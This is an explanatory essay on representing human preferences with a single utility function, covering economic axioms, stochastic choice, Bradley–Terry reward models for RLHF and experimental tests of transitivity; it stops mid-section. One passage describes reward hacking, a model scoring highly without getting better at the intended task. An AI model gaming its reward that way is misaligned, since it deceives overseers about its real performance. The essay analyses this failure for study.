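# What Is Lost When Human Behavior Is Reduced to a Single Utility Function

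## What does it mean to describe a person by a utility function?

A utility function assigns a single number to each option a person might face, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. Economists have used utility functions for more than a century to describe consumers, and decision theorists use them to describe choice under risk. Since the late 2010s, AI developers have also fitted them to human judgments and then trained AI systems to score well on the fitted function. Each of these uses reduces many facts about people (what they chose, how often, against which alternatives and for what reasons) to one number per option, and only some of those facts can be recovered from the numbers.

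### From choices to numbers

Suppose that Nora is looking for a flat and has three to choose from.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1,000 | 40 m² | 10 minutes |
| B | €900 | 55 m² | 35 minutes |
| C | €700 | 70 m² | 60 minutes |

Suppose a person would take A over B, B over C, and A over C. Her preference relation states, for every pair of options, whether each is at least as good for her as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses this comparison to define strict preference and indifference. A person strictly prefers A to B when A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. She is indifferent when each is at least as good as the other.

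These are preferences with everything taken into account. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains that economists treat whatever influences a choice, apart from the person's beliefs and the limits on what is available, as part of the preference. If Nora takes the small flat because of the commute, an economist would say that she prefers it, even if she tells a friend that she prefers the big one. The options must be described just as fully, so flat A when Nora works in the center is a different option from flat A when she works at home.

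The same chapter uses a sheet of lined paper to show how to turn the relation into numbers. Nora writes the flats she prefers on higher rows and flats she finds equally good on the same row. She can number the rows however she likes, as long as higher rows get higher numbers. These numbers are a utility representation, which exists only if she can compare every pair of flats and her comparisons are not circular.

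One such numbering gives A, B and C the values 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 100, 99 and 1. Both describe Nora's ranking, as does any other set of numbers that keeps the order. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal because only the order of the numbers has meaning. The gap of 98 between B and C in the second numbering does not mean that Nora dislikes C.

Utility in this sense is a place in a ranking. Jeremy Bentham and other early utilitarians thought of it as a sensation with an intensity and a duration, but Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure it accurately and that social scientists should settle for the order of people's preferences. On the modern reading, A has the higher number because Nora prefers it, so the number is not her reason for choosing A.

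For some purposes, such as comparing gambles, knowing the order of someone's preferences is not enough. Suppose a letting agent offers Nora either flat B for certain or a coin flip between A and C. With the first set of numbers, the coin flip has an average utility of (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, the same as B. With the second set, its average is 50.5, far below B's 99, even though both sets rank the flats in the same order.

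Cardinal utility removes this freedom by giving meaning to the relative sizes of differences in utility. It is usually measured with gambles. If C has utility 0 and A has utility 1, the utility of B is the probability p at which Nora is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. If she is indifferent at p = 0.8, B has utility 0.8. Provided her preferences over lotteries satisfy some further axioms, the resulting function ranks every lottery by its average utility, and only its zero point and unit can be changed, which means replacing U with aU + b, where a is greater than zero.

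Temperature scales work the same way. If we multiply Nora's utilities by 50 and add 10, the values for C, B and A become 10, 50 and 60. The step from C to B is still four times the step from B to A. But the ratio of A to B changes from 1.25 to 1.2, so that ratio is meaningless, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. It is disputed whether the steps measure how strongly Nora prefers one flat to another or only how she feels about risk.

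### Choices that vary

The discussion so far treats Nora's answers as fixed, but real people often answer differently when asked the same question again. According to the textbook *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025), the share of reversals is substantial whether the trials are minutes or days apart. Agranov and Ortoleva's *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022) reviews experiments in which subjects chose repeatedly between gambles, and reports that almost all subjects switched at least once and most switched often.

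Forgetting doesn't fully explain these inconsistent answers. In a 2017 experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva told subjects they would be asked the same question several times in a row, and 71 percent still gave differing answers. They did so almost exclusively on hard questions, where neither option was clearly better. About 29 percent paid to let a coin decide. The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. A German clearinghouse for university admissions had applicants submit several rankings of universities at the same time, knowing that one drawn at random would count. Fourteen percent submitted contradictory rankings when they had no strategic reason to.

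There are three main explanations for why a person might choose differently when offered the same two options again, and each probably holds some of the time. The person's preferences may shift from moment to moment, so that a utility function describes them only at one moment. The preferences may be stable while the person makes mistakes, in which case the function describes the stable ranking behind the noisy choices. Or the person may want to randomize, perhaps from being unsure, and the function is then an incomplete account of someone who had no settled ranking of the two options. Agranov and Ortoleva note that predictions in new situations and judgments of welfare vary greatly depending on which explanation is assumed.

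Modern models set that question aside and predict how often a person will choose each option. The most widely used model for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952. It gives each option a score u, and the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = u(A) − u(B)

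A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 percent. If Nora's scores are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, she should pick A over B about 73 percent of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C about 88 percent of the time. The first two frequencies determine the third, a restriction that her actual choices may or may not satisfy.

One derivation of the formula, included in the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), assumes that each option has a fixed utility plus a random disturbance, drawn afresh on each occasion from the roughly bell-shaped Gumbel distribution. The person chooses whichever option has the higher total at that moment. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, because only the gaps matter, but doubling every score raises the 73 percent to 88. The amount of randomness therefore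 sets the unit of the scale, and the gap between two flats measures how reliably Nora picks one over the other, which is not obviously the same as how much better she thinks it is. In the 2017 experiment, differences in expected utility poorly predicted which questions made people waver.

### Utility functions fitted to human feedback

The same formula is now used to train AI systems. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. It is trained mostly on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, a response that somebody preferred, and a response that the person rejected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as the basis of the most common training objective. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns a high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability.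 It is about 0.31 when the preferred response scores 1 point above the rejected one and about 1.31 when it scores 1 point below.

A reward model is thus a utility function fitted to human comparisons, with responses in place of flats. Unlike Nora's, it computes the score from the text, so it also scores responses that no person has compared. Its comparisons also usually come from many people rather than one, and they judge under instructions and time pressure. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, they may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The function therefore need not be any particular person's utility function.

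Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train another model. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) describes the procedure. The researchers trained a model to write summaries, collected human comparisons between pairs of summaries, fitted a reward model to those comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning (training in which a system tries out responses and shifts toward the ones that score well) to raise the summarizer's reward. With length controlled for, summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained this way got higher ratings than the human-written reference summaries for a collection of news articles.

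Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the AI system on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It still has an implicit score, which depends on how much more likely the trained system is than the starting system to produce a given response. The Bradley–Terry formula still links that score to the comparisons.

### Three uses of the same numbers

A utility function can summarize a person's choices, measure their welfare, or give a machine an objective. RLHF takes a function built for the first purpose and uses it for the third, which is easy to miss because the numbers stay the same.

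As a summary of Nora's choices, the function only has to predict what she will pick, so it is better if it captures her bad habits as well as her considered tastes.

A utility function that measures welfare should rank options by how good they are for the person. Choices can mislead here because they depend on beliefs. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, where Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison, although he could still elope with her. An observer who inferred his preferences from his choice alone would conclude that he would rather die than elope. The chapter treats this as an argument against defining preference by choice at all. The argument seems right, because Romeo's choice is evidence of what he wanted only when combined with a premise about what he believed.

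When a utility function is used as a machine's objective, it determines which outcomes the machine brings about. Accurate predictions are weaker evidence for the function here than they seem, because the machine may produce options quite unlike those in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons withheld from training, its calibration (whether predictions made with 73 percent confidence come true 73 percent of the time) and the behavior it leads to. It also warns against reading the model's raw score as an absolute utility.

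### Misfit, underdetermination and error under maximization

Describing a person by a single utility function can go wrong in three separate ways, and fixing one problem may not help with the others.

Misfit is the part of the choices that no single utility function can reproduce, however much data there is. Circular preferences count as misfit, but randomness alone does not, because a model of frequencies can accommodate it. Suppose that over many repetitions Nora picks A over B 70 percent of the time, B over C 70 percent of the time, and C over A 70 percent of the time. No scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If each pair comes up equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three flats the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair, so it omits three clear regularities in her behavior.

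Fang and colleagues observe that n options have n(n − 1)/2 separate pairwise frequencies, while the Bradley–Terry model has only n − 1 free numbers to match them with. With three flats, the model has two numbers to match three frequencies, and with a hundred it has 99 to match 4,950. Fitting the model still returns an answer when the data don't fit it. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that this answer is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true frequencies, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Two research teams could therefore put the same options to the same people and get different utility functions, even with unlimited data, because they asked about each pair at different rates.

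The opposite problem is underdetermination, where several different functions explain the same choices equally well. This can be harmless, as when the functions differ only by a constant added to every score. It does harm when functions that fit the same data differ on something important, as Nora's two numberings did on the coin flip. Missing comparisons have a similar effect. If Nora has compared flats within Lisbon and within Porto, but never across the two cities, adding 10 to every Porto score would not change any prediction about her recorded choices. Reward models have the same gap when their data only compare responses to the same prompt, so their scores don't show whether a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to another. Beliefs add further ambiguity, since Nora may have refused flat C because she hates long commutes or because she is mistaken about how slow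 the train is.

Error under maximization appears only when somebody acts on the function. Suppose a function fitted to Nora's choices among ordinary flats predicts them very well by giving higher scores for lower rent and more space. A program then searches a million listings for the highest score and returns a fraudulent listing for a palace at €50 a month. Nora never had to choose between a real flat and a fake one, so the function fitted to her choices doesn't score fakes lower, and the search picked the listing it overrated most. In AI training, the corresponding failure is called reward hacking, which Pukdee and colleagues describe as a model reaching high scores without getting better at the tasks the scores were supposed to reflect.

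## What must be true of preferences before a utility function exists?

A representation theorem lists conditions, called axioms, and proves that anyone whose preferences meet them has a utility function of a certain kind. A utility function that ranks a few flats requires only two axioms. Ranking gambles by their average utility requires four, and economists have argued about one of the four since the 1950s.

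### Finitely many options

When there are finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee that a utility function exists. One such function assigns each option the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If someone prefers flat A to flat B and flat B to flat C, then A gets 3 because it is at least as good as all three, B gets 2 and C gets 1.

To see why this always works, suppose Nora finds x at least as good as y. By transitivity, she finds x at least as good as everything y is at least as good as, so x's count can't be lower than y's. If she strictly prefers x, its count must be higher, because it includes x itself and y's count doesn't. Since completeness lets her compare every pair, two options with the same count must be equally good for her.

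A utility function can represent preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and if one number is at least as large as a second, and the second is at least as large as a third, then the first is at least as large as the third. Preferences that match an assignment of numbers must therefore have the same two properties. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, points out that both are necessary for sets of options of any size.

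An observer often sees which flat Nora picks from a list but not how she compares each pair. Lecture slides from Columbia University give two conditions under which her picks amount to maximizing a utility function. First, if she would pick a flat from a long list, she must still pick it when other flats are removed. Second, if she would be content with either of two flats on a short list, adding more flats must not leave her content with only one of them.

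The result also holds for infinitely many options, as long as they can be numbered one, two, three and so on. Fishburn's proof assigns utilities to the options one at a time. An option preferred to all the earlier ones gets a higher utility than any of them, one ranked below them all gets a lower utility, and one that falls in between gets a fraction between its neighbors' utilities. This is always possible because there is a fraction between any two different numbers.

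### Continuous quantities and lexicographic preferences

When options vary continuously, the number line can run out of room to rank them. Suppose commutes and floor areas can take any value, and Nora always takes the flat with the shorter commute, considering size only when two commutes are equal. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because a dictionary orders words the same way, by first letter and then by second. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but no utility function represents them.

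If two flats have the same commute but one is 50 m² and the other is 60 m², the larger needs a higher utility, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Each possible commute has such a gap, and the gaps can't overlap, because both flats with a shorter commute must score above both flats with a longer one. Each gap contains a fraction, so every commute would have its own fraction. But there are too few fractions for this, because mathematicians can number the fractions one by one but can't do the same for the possible commutes, which lie on a continuous scale.

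Fishburn gives the exact condition for a utility function to exist on such large sets. Besides completeness and transitivity, there must be a countable collection of options (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) such that whenever Nora prefers x to y and neither is equivalent to a member of the collection, some member ranks strictly between them. He concedes that this condition has no simple intuitive meaning.

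In 1954, Gérard Debreu used a more natural axiom, continuity. Preferences are continuous if they never flip at the end of a gradual change. If every option in a sequence is at least as good as y, and the sequence closes in on x, then x is at least as good as y too, and the same holds with "at most as good". Debreu proved that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over ordinary bundles of quantities have a continuous utility function. Lexicographic preferences fail his axiom. A 20 m² flat beats a 60 m² flat that is 30 minutes away if the small flat is 29.9 or 29.99 minutes away, but loses if it is exactly 30 minutes away.

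Such a failure is hard to detect in data. If listings give commutes in whole minutes and every flat is smaller than 1,000 m², the formula "size minus 1,000 times minutes" reproduces Nora's lexicographic ranking perfectly. The formula replaces her absolute priority with a very steep exchange rate of 1,000 m² per minute. In *The Foundations of Utility*, Chipman (1960) kept the priority by giving each option a list of numbers and comparing the lists in dictionary order. His result needs no assumptions about the options, but utility is then no longer a single number.

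### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

So far the numbers express only order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern obtained a cardinal function in 1947 by asking for preferences over lotteries, in which each outcome has a known probability. They needed four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, Nora prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N.
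- Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, then some chance of L, with N otherwise, is exactly as good for her as M.
- Independence: she prefers L to M if and only if she prefers a chance p of L, with N otherwise, to the same chance p of M, with N otherwise. This holds for every N and every p above zero.

Continuity fails if an outcome is so bad that a person won't accept even the smallest chance of it. Suppose a fourth flat has a deadly gas leak, and Nora would rather have C for certain than any gamble between A and the leaking flat, even if the chance of getting the leaking flat is one in a billion. Then no gamble between those two is exactly as good to her as C, and the leaking flat can't be given a finite value on her scale.

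The argument for independence is that if the chance p doesn't come up, Nora gets N whichever lottery she chose, so N gives her no reason to favor either. The argument depends on her getting only one of the outcomes. In *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) note that few people's tastes would satisfy the axiom for real mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar. Someone may prefer plain milk to plain sugar but still prefer sugar to milk in coffee, because the ingredients end up in the same cup.

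Nora's scale runs from 0 for flat C to 1 for flat A. Flat B sits at 0.8 because she is indifferent between B and an 80 percent chance of A, with C otherwise. Suppose she is also indifferent between another flat, D, and a 30 percent chance of A on the same terms, which puts D at 0.3. Continuity guarantees that these indifference points exist.

Now the agent offers her a choice between two lotteries. The first is a coin flip between B and D. The second gives her A with probability 60 percent and C otherwise. By independence, she can replace B in the coin flip with the gamble she finds equally good, and D with its own. The coin flip then becomes a lottery over A and C alone, with a chance of A of

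0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

The second lottery offers a 60 percent chance of A, so it is better. (Independence also implies that a higher chance of the better flat is better.) The 0.55 calculated for the coin flip is its average utility. The same replacement works for any lottery, so Nora ranks all lotteries by average utility.

Suppose another function V also ranks every lottery by its average. Since Nora is indifferent between B and the 80 percent gamble, V must satisfy V(B) = 0.8 V(A) + 0.2 V(C). Choosing V(A) and V(C) therefore fixes V(B), and likewise the value of every other flat. That choice only sets the unit and the zero point.

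Squaring the original utilities would keep the flats in the same order but lower B's utility to 0.64, below the 0.8 average utility of a gamble she finds equally good.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the method to choices without known probabilities. Nora now chooses among acts, each of which has a consequence in every possible state of the world. Renting flat C, for example, has one consequence if the new metro line opens this year and another if it doesn't.

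Savage kept completeness and transitivity but replaced independence with the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequence whenever the line doesn't open, changing that shared consequence must not change which act she prefers.

Other axioms separate her beliefs from her tastes. If Nora would rather bet on the line's opening than on rain tomorrow when the prize is €100, she must make the same choice when it is €1,000. An observer can then conclude that she thinks the opening is more likely. To get exact probabilities from such comparisons, Savage also assumed that she can divide the world into events as improbable as needed, for instance by adding long runs of coin tosses. From preferences alone, he derived a single probability for each event and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

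This seems to settle whether Nora refused flat C because she hates commuting or because she is wrong about the train, but only given her preferences over a vast range of acts, including imaginary ones that no landlord offers. Her actual choices of flats reveal very few of these preferences. It also assumes that a consequence is equally good in whatever state it occurs, which her choices don't establish either.

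### Dropping completeness

Even the founders of the theory doubted completeness. McCarthy and colleagues quote von Neumann and Morgenstern, who found it "very dubious" whether the axiom was an appropriate idealization, and Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think that rationality constrains only the judgments a person holds and doesn't require her to have a judgment about everything. Most decision theorists ask only that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without contradiction.

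Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Fishburn imagines someone who thinks $1,000 is about the right amount of funding for a project. She prefers $955 to $950, because it is closer, but has no sure preference between either amount and $1,080. If she were indifferent in both cases, $950 and $955 would each be as good to her as $1,080, and therefore as good as each other, but she prefers $955.

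The same can happen on Nora's utility scale. Suppose she is sure that she prefers B to any gamble with at most a 60 percent chance of A, and that she prefers any gamble with at least a 90 percent chance of A to B. In between, she can't decide. Two utility functions describe her, both with A at 1 and C at 0, but one puts B at 0.6 and the other at 0.9. Both rank a 95 percent gamble above B, as she does. They disagree about a 75 percent gamble, and there she has no preference.

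Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that if preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, then there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an average utility. McCarthy and colleagues found that the usual continuity axiom is enough when there are countably many outcomes. When there are uncountably many, they found preferences that satisfy independence and the usual continuity axiom but have no such set.

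Aumann's theorem gives a single function even when preferences are incomplete. The function always ranks the preferred lottery higher, but it may also rank one lottery above another when the person has no preference between them. Fishburn proves a similar result for options without probabilities. For Nora, giving B a utility of 0.75 would never contradict a preference she has, but it would add many she lacks, such as a preference for a 76 percent gamble over B. A utility of 0.65 or 0.85 would fit her preferences equally well. Her incomplete preferences cause both misfit, because no single function can express the gap, and underdetermination, because many functions are consistent with the preferences she does have.

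A set of functions can also describe a group. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions decision makers made up of several people, each with their own utility function. If the group ranks one option above another only when all its members agree, its preferences will usually be incomplete even if each member's are complete.

When the probabilities are also unknown, gaps in preferences can come from beliefs as well as tastes. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that a set of expected-utility functions then represents the person's preferences. In these functions, the value of a consequence may depend on the state in which it occurs, but at least one function in the set must separate into a probability and a utility.

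### Dropping independence

Experiments have produced the most evidence against the independence axiom. *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (Machina, 1982) starts from the finding that people systematically violate it, most famously in the Allais paradox.

Lotteries over three outcomes can be drawn as points in a triangle, where each corner stands for getting one outcome for certain. Each of Nora's indifference curves joins lotteries that are equally good for her. If she satisfies all four axioms, the curves are straight parallel lines, because the lotteries on each curve have the same average utility.

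In work from the mid-1980s, Eddie Dekel replaced independence with the assumption that when two lotteries are equally good, every mixture of them is just as good. The result still looks much like expected utility. The indifference lines remain straight, but they can fan out across the triangle instead of running parallel, so a person's trade-offs between outcomes can differ from one line to the next.

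Machina allowed the lines to bend, as long as they bend smoothly. A small piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so for small changes around any lottery, Nora behaves almost as if she were maximizing the average of some utility function. Machina called this a local utility function, and it can change with the starting lottery. Nora may therefore be more cautious about small risks when she is nearly certain of a good flat than when she has only a slim chance of one. Much of the economic analysis of risk still holds because it depends only on the local functions, but flat B no longer has a single utility that applies in every gamble.

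### Dropping transitivity

Without transitivity, even ranking the options fails. Peter Fishburn's solution was to attach numbers to pairs. His function φ(p, q) is positive when the person prefers p to q, negative when she prefers q to p, and zero when she is indifferent. Swapping the two lotteries changes only the sign. For a lottery, φ is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Expected utility is the special case where φ(p, q) is just the utility of p minus the utility of q. The article *SSB utility theory* (1984) describes the approach as dropping independence as well as transitivity, while keeping continuity. (SSB stands for "skew-symmetric bilinear", the technical name for the sign rule and the averaging.)

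Suppose Nora prefers flat A to B, B to C and C to A, with φ equal to 1 in each case. She is offered a choice between A and a lottery that gives each flat a one-third chance. When the lottery is compared with A, outcome A contributes 0, B contributes −1 because she prefers A to B, and C contributes +1 because she prefers C to A. The average is zero, so she is indifferent between the lottery and A and, by symmetry, between the lottery and each of the other flats. The function describes her cycle and still predicts her choices between gambles, but it needs a separate number for every pair of flats.

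Fishburn's *Nontransitive Preferences* uses an example with four acts to show how preferences could form a cycle. Each act gives a prize that depends on which of four equally likely states occurs.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Second | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Third | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
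| Fourth | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

Savage's theory implies indifference among all four acts, because each offers the same prizes with the same probabilities. But the first act pays $1,000 more than the second in three states and $3,000 less in the remaining one, and the same is true of the second compared with the third, the third with the fourth, and the fourth with the first. If a person counts a $1,000 advantage as 1 and a $3,000 disadvantage as 2, the average is (3 × 1 − 2) / 4 = 0.25, so she prefers each act to the next and her preferences form a cycle. If she dreads regret and counts the large disadvantage as 5, the cycle reverses. She agrees with Savage only if she counts it as exactly 3.

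Fishburn thought that reasonable people sometimes have such preferences and that other decision theorists had no good reason to be averse to them. Critics reply that a trader could keep taking money from such a person by selling her one swap after another, though philosophers dispute how much this argument proves.

### Limits of the theorems

All of these results show only that a utility function exists if preferences satisfy the axioms. Experiments have to test whether anyone's preferences do, and Aumann thought all the expected-utility axioms were implausible as descriptions of people. The axioms also cover every possible lottery, while an observer sees only a few choices. A utility function that fits Nora's answers to twenty questions gives some evidence about her twenty-first answer, but it doesn't show that her preferences satisfy the axioms for all lotteries.

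The theorems also don't show that Nora has a utility function in her head. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as whatever makes averaging legitimate. Nora could make the same choices with a different calculation. She could give each flat a weight of e raised to the power of its utility, which is about 2.72 for A, 2.23 for B, 1.35 for D and 1 for C. She could then evaluate a lottery by raising each weight to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The coin flip between B and D comes to about 1.73 and the 60 percent gamble to about 1.82, so she would still prefer the 60 percent gamble. The two methods agree on every lottery because the product is always e raised to the power of the average utility. The uniqueness result applies only to functions whose values are averaged to evaluate lotteries.

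The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* make the same point about Savage's theorem, that another formula might match the person's psychology better. They add that inference to the best explanation still seems to favor the expected-utility reading, on which the probabilities and utilities are her actual beliefs and desires. That may be right for someone who satisfies the axioms, but since the rival formulas predict the same choices, support for it has to come from something else, such as how she deliberates or what she reports.

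## Do people rank all options, and without cycles?

Every utility function, even one that only ranks options, requires complete and transitive preferences. Completeness is hard to test because most experiments don't let people decline to choose. Researchers have tested transitivity for more than fifty years, and they still disagree about how to interpret the choices eight students made in the 1960s.

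### Gaps in preferences

Suppose Nora is torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinetist, and thinks neither career is better than the other. The law firm then raises its offer by €500 a year. She would rather be a lawyer with the raise than without it, but she is still torn between law and the clarinet. As in Fishburn's example of the project budget, she had no preference between the careers at the start, but she wasn't indifferent between them. If she had considered them equally good, then anything better than law, including law with the raise, would also have been better than the clarinet.

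Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz used it in the 1980s to argue that some options are incommensurable. Ruth Chang later used it as the first step in arguing that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Both were writing about which option is better, but the argument has the same form when applied to which option a person prefers.

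The argument assumes transitivity, so a defender of completeness could reject that axiom instead. Perhaps Nora's "indifference" only means that she can't detect a difference, as with two cups of coffee that differ by a few grains of sugar. This reply is weak here, because she notices the €500 at once when she compares the two law jobs. A defender could also say that she is uncertain how each life would turn out. But someone who maximizes average utility already averages over that uncertainty, so a raise would still break a tie. For this reply to work, Nora would have to be uncertain about her own ranking, which is possible, but a ranking she can't consult does little to guide her choices.

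Most experiments can't detect such gaps. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) point out in *Transitivity of Preferences* that making people pick one of two options builds completeness into every recorded answer. This is a strong assumption. Five options can be ranked from best to worst without ties in 120 ways, but allowing ties and gaps gives more than a thousand times as many transitive preference relations.

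Forcing people to choose can also make a gap in their ranking look like a cycle. If Nora has to choose, she might pick the clarinet over law with the raise one day, and law without the raise over the clarinet another day. She would also pick law with the raise over law without it. These three choices form a cycle, but only the last one expresses a preference.

Some experiments therefore let people avoid choosing, for example by flipping a coin, which some of Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects paid to do. By the independence axiom, a coin flip between two equally good options is as good as either, and a flip between unequal options is worse than the better one. So a person who satisfies the axiom and can rank the options, even as equals, has no reason to pay for a flip. Paying shows that completeness or independence fails, but not which. Nora might be unable to rank the options, or she might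 have complete preferences and like to hedge.

A sharper test, based on the small-improvement argument, is to keep improving one option and see whether she still asks for the coin. An indifferent person would stop asking for it after the first improvement, though someone who likes to hedge might continue for longer. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) cites Cettolin and Riedl (2019), Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) and Halevy and colleagues (2023) as recent evidence that completeness fails in economic choices.

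### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky designed five gambles to test whether he could reliably produce cycles in people's preferences. He was not testing whether preferences are transitive in general.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
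| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighboring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and take the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference in chances between a and e is easy to see, so he expected the same people to choose e over a, which completes a cycle. Under this rule, which he called a lexicographic semiorder, a person compares the chances of winning first and considers the prizes only when the chances are too close to matter.

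Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a short preliminary test and invited back the eight whose answers leaned toward the pattern he predicted. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. For six of the eight, the majority choices formed a cycle. One student chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but chose a over e only 15 percent of the time. Tversky's statistical test rejected transitivity for five students.

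The students had not noticed. One described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had conceived it. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. When Tversky gave 36 other students the preliminary test, 13 showed the predicted pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning. In an experiment on choosing college applicants, he again selected the students most likely to have cycles, and tailored the applicants to the size of difference each student had tended to ignore. About 31 percent of the triples of applicants were cyclic, compared with the 20 percent he would have expected if the students' preferences were transitive but their choices were noisy.

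Tversky traced the cycles to the way people compare options. A person may compare two options attribute by attribute and add up the advantages on each side, instead of giving each option its own score, which would rule out cycles. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this method is guaranteed to avoid cycles only if every advantage counts in proportion to its size. People who disregard small differences, or give large ones extra weight, don't meet that condition.

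### When shifting rankings look like a cycle

Since the students' answers varied, Tversky used a version of transitivity for frequencies, called weak stochastic transitivity. It requires that if a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she also chooses A over C at least half the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues show that someone can break this rule without ever having a cyclic preference. In their example, a student repeatedly offers his advisor a choice between two of three meeting places. Her location changes from day to day, and she always picks the nearer of the two.

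| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni center | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni center |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni center | Library |

She chooses the alumni center over the library on two days out of three, the library over the coffee shop on two out of three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center on two out of three. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though she ranks the places by distance every time.

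Regenwetter and colleagues therefore prefer a different condition, the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Suppose a person's ranking shifts, but A is above B on 90 percent of occasions and B is above C on 90 percent. Then both must be true on at least 80 percent of occasions, and on all of those A is above C. If she chooses A over C only 70 percent of the time, shifting rankings can't explain her choices, even though those choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. The advisor's choices violate weak stochastic transitivity but satisfy the triangle inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1, the most it allows. Nora's imagined cycle among the flats, with 70 percent for each pair, violates both conditions, since 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 is 1.1.

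If the advisor's ranking changes from day to day, her preferences can still be transitive on each day, but she needs a different utility function for each one. The best single Bradley–Terry fit to her choices gives all three places the same score, as it did for Nora's flats. Her choices count as misfit whether they come from shifting rankings or from a cycle. However, an observer who knew which day it was could predict her choices perfectly with one function per day, while no such information would let utility functions do the same for someone whose preferences are cyclic at every moment.

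### Are Tversky's cycles real?

In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne showed that Tversky's test relied on a standard formula that doesn't hold for hypotheses made up of inequalities. Their corrected test found a significant violation for only one of the eight students. Regenwetter and colleagues later tested the triangle inequality on the same data. Six students' raw choice rates violated it, but only one did so clearly, and another was borderline. Even the choices of the student who picked a over e just 15 percent of the time could have come from shifting rankings and chance variation in the sample.

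They also reran the experiment with 18 students whom they had not selected for cycles. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of gambles. One set was Tversky's with larger prizes, another had equal average winnings, and the third offered prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. One student clearly broke the triangle inequality in both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did with the non-cash prizes. The test detected about 77 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen violations in a simulation. But Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of cyclic preferences might fit the same data.

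Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence against transitivity was weak, but objected to testing it with choice frequencies for separate pairs, because these don't show which answers a person gave together. In the table below, the cyclic person is Birnbaum's example, and the person who makes mistakes comes from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues.

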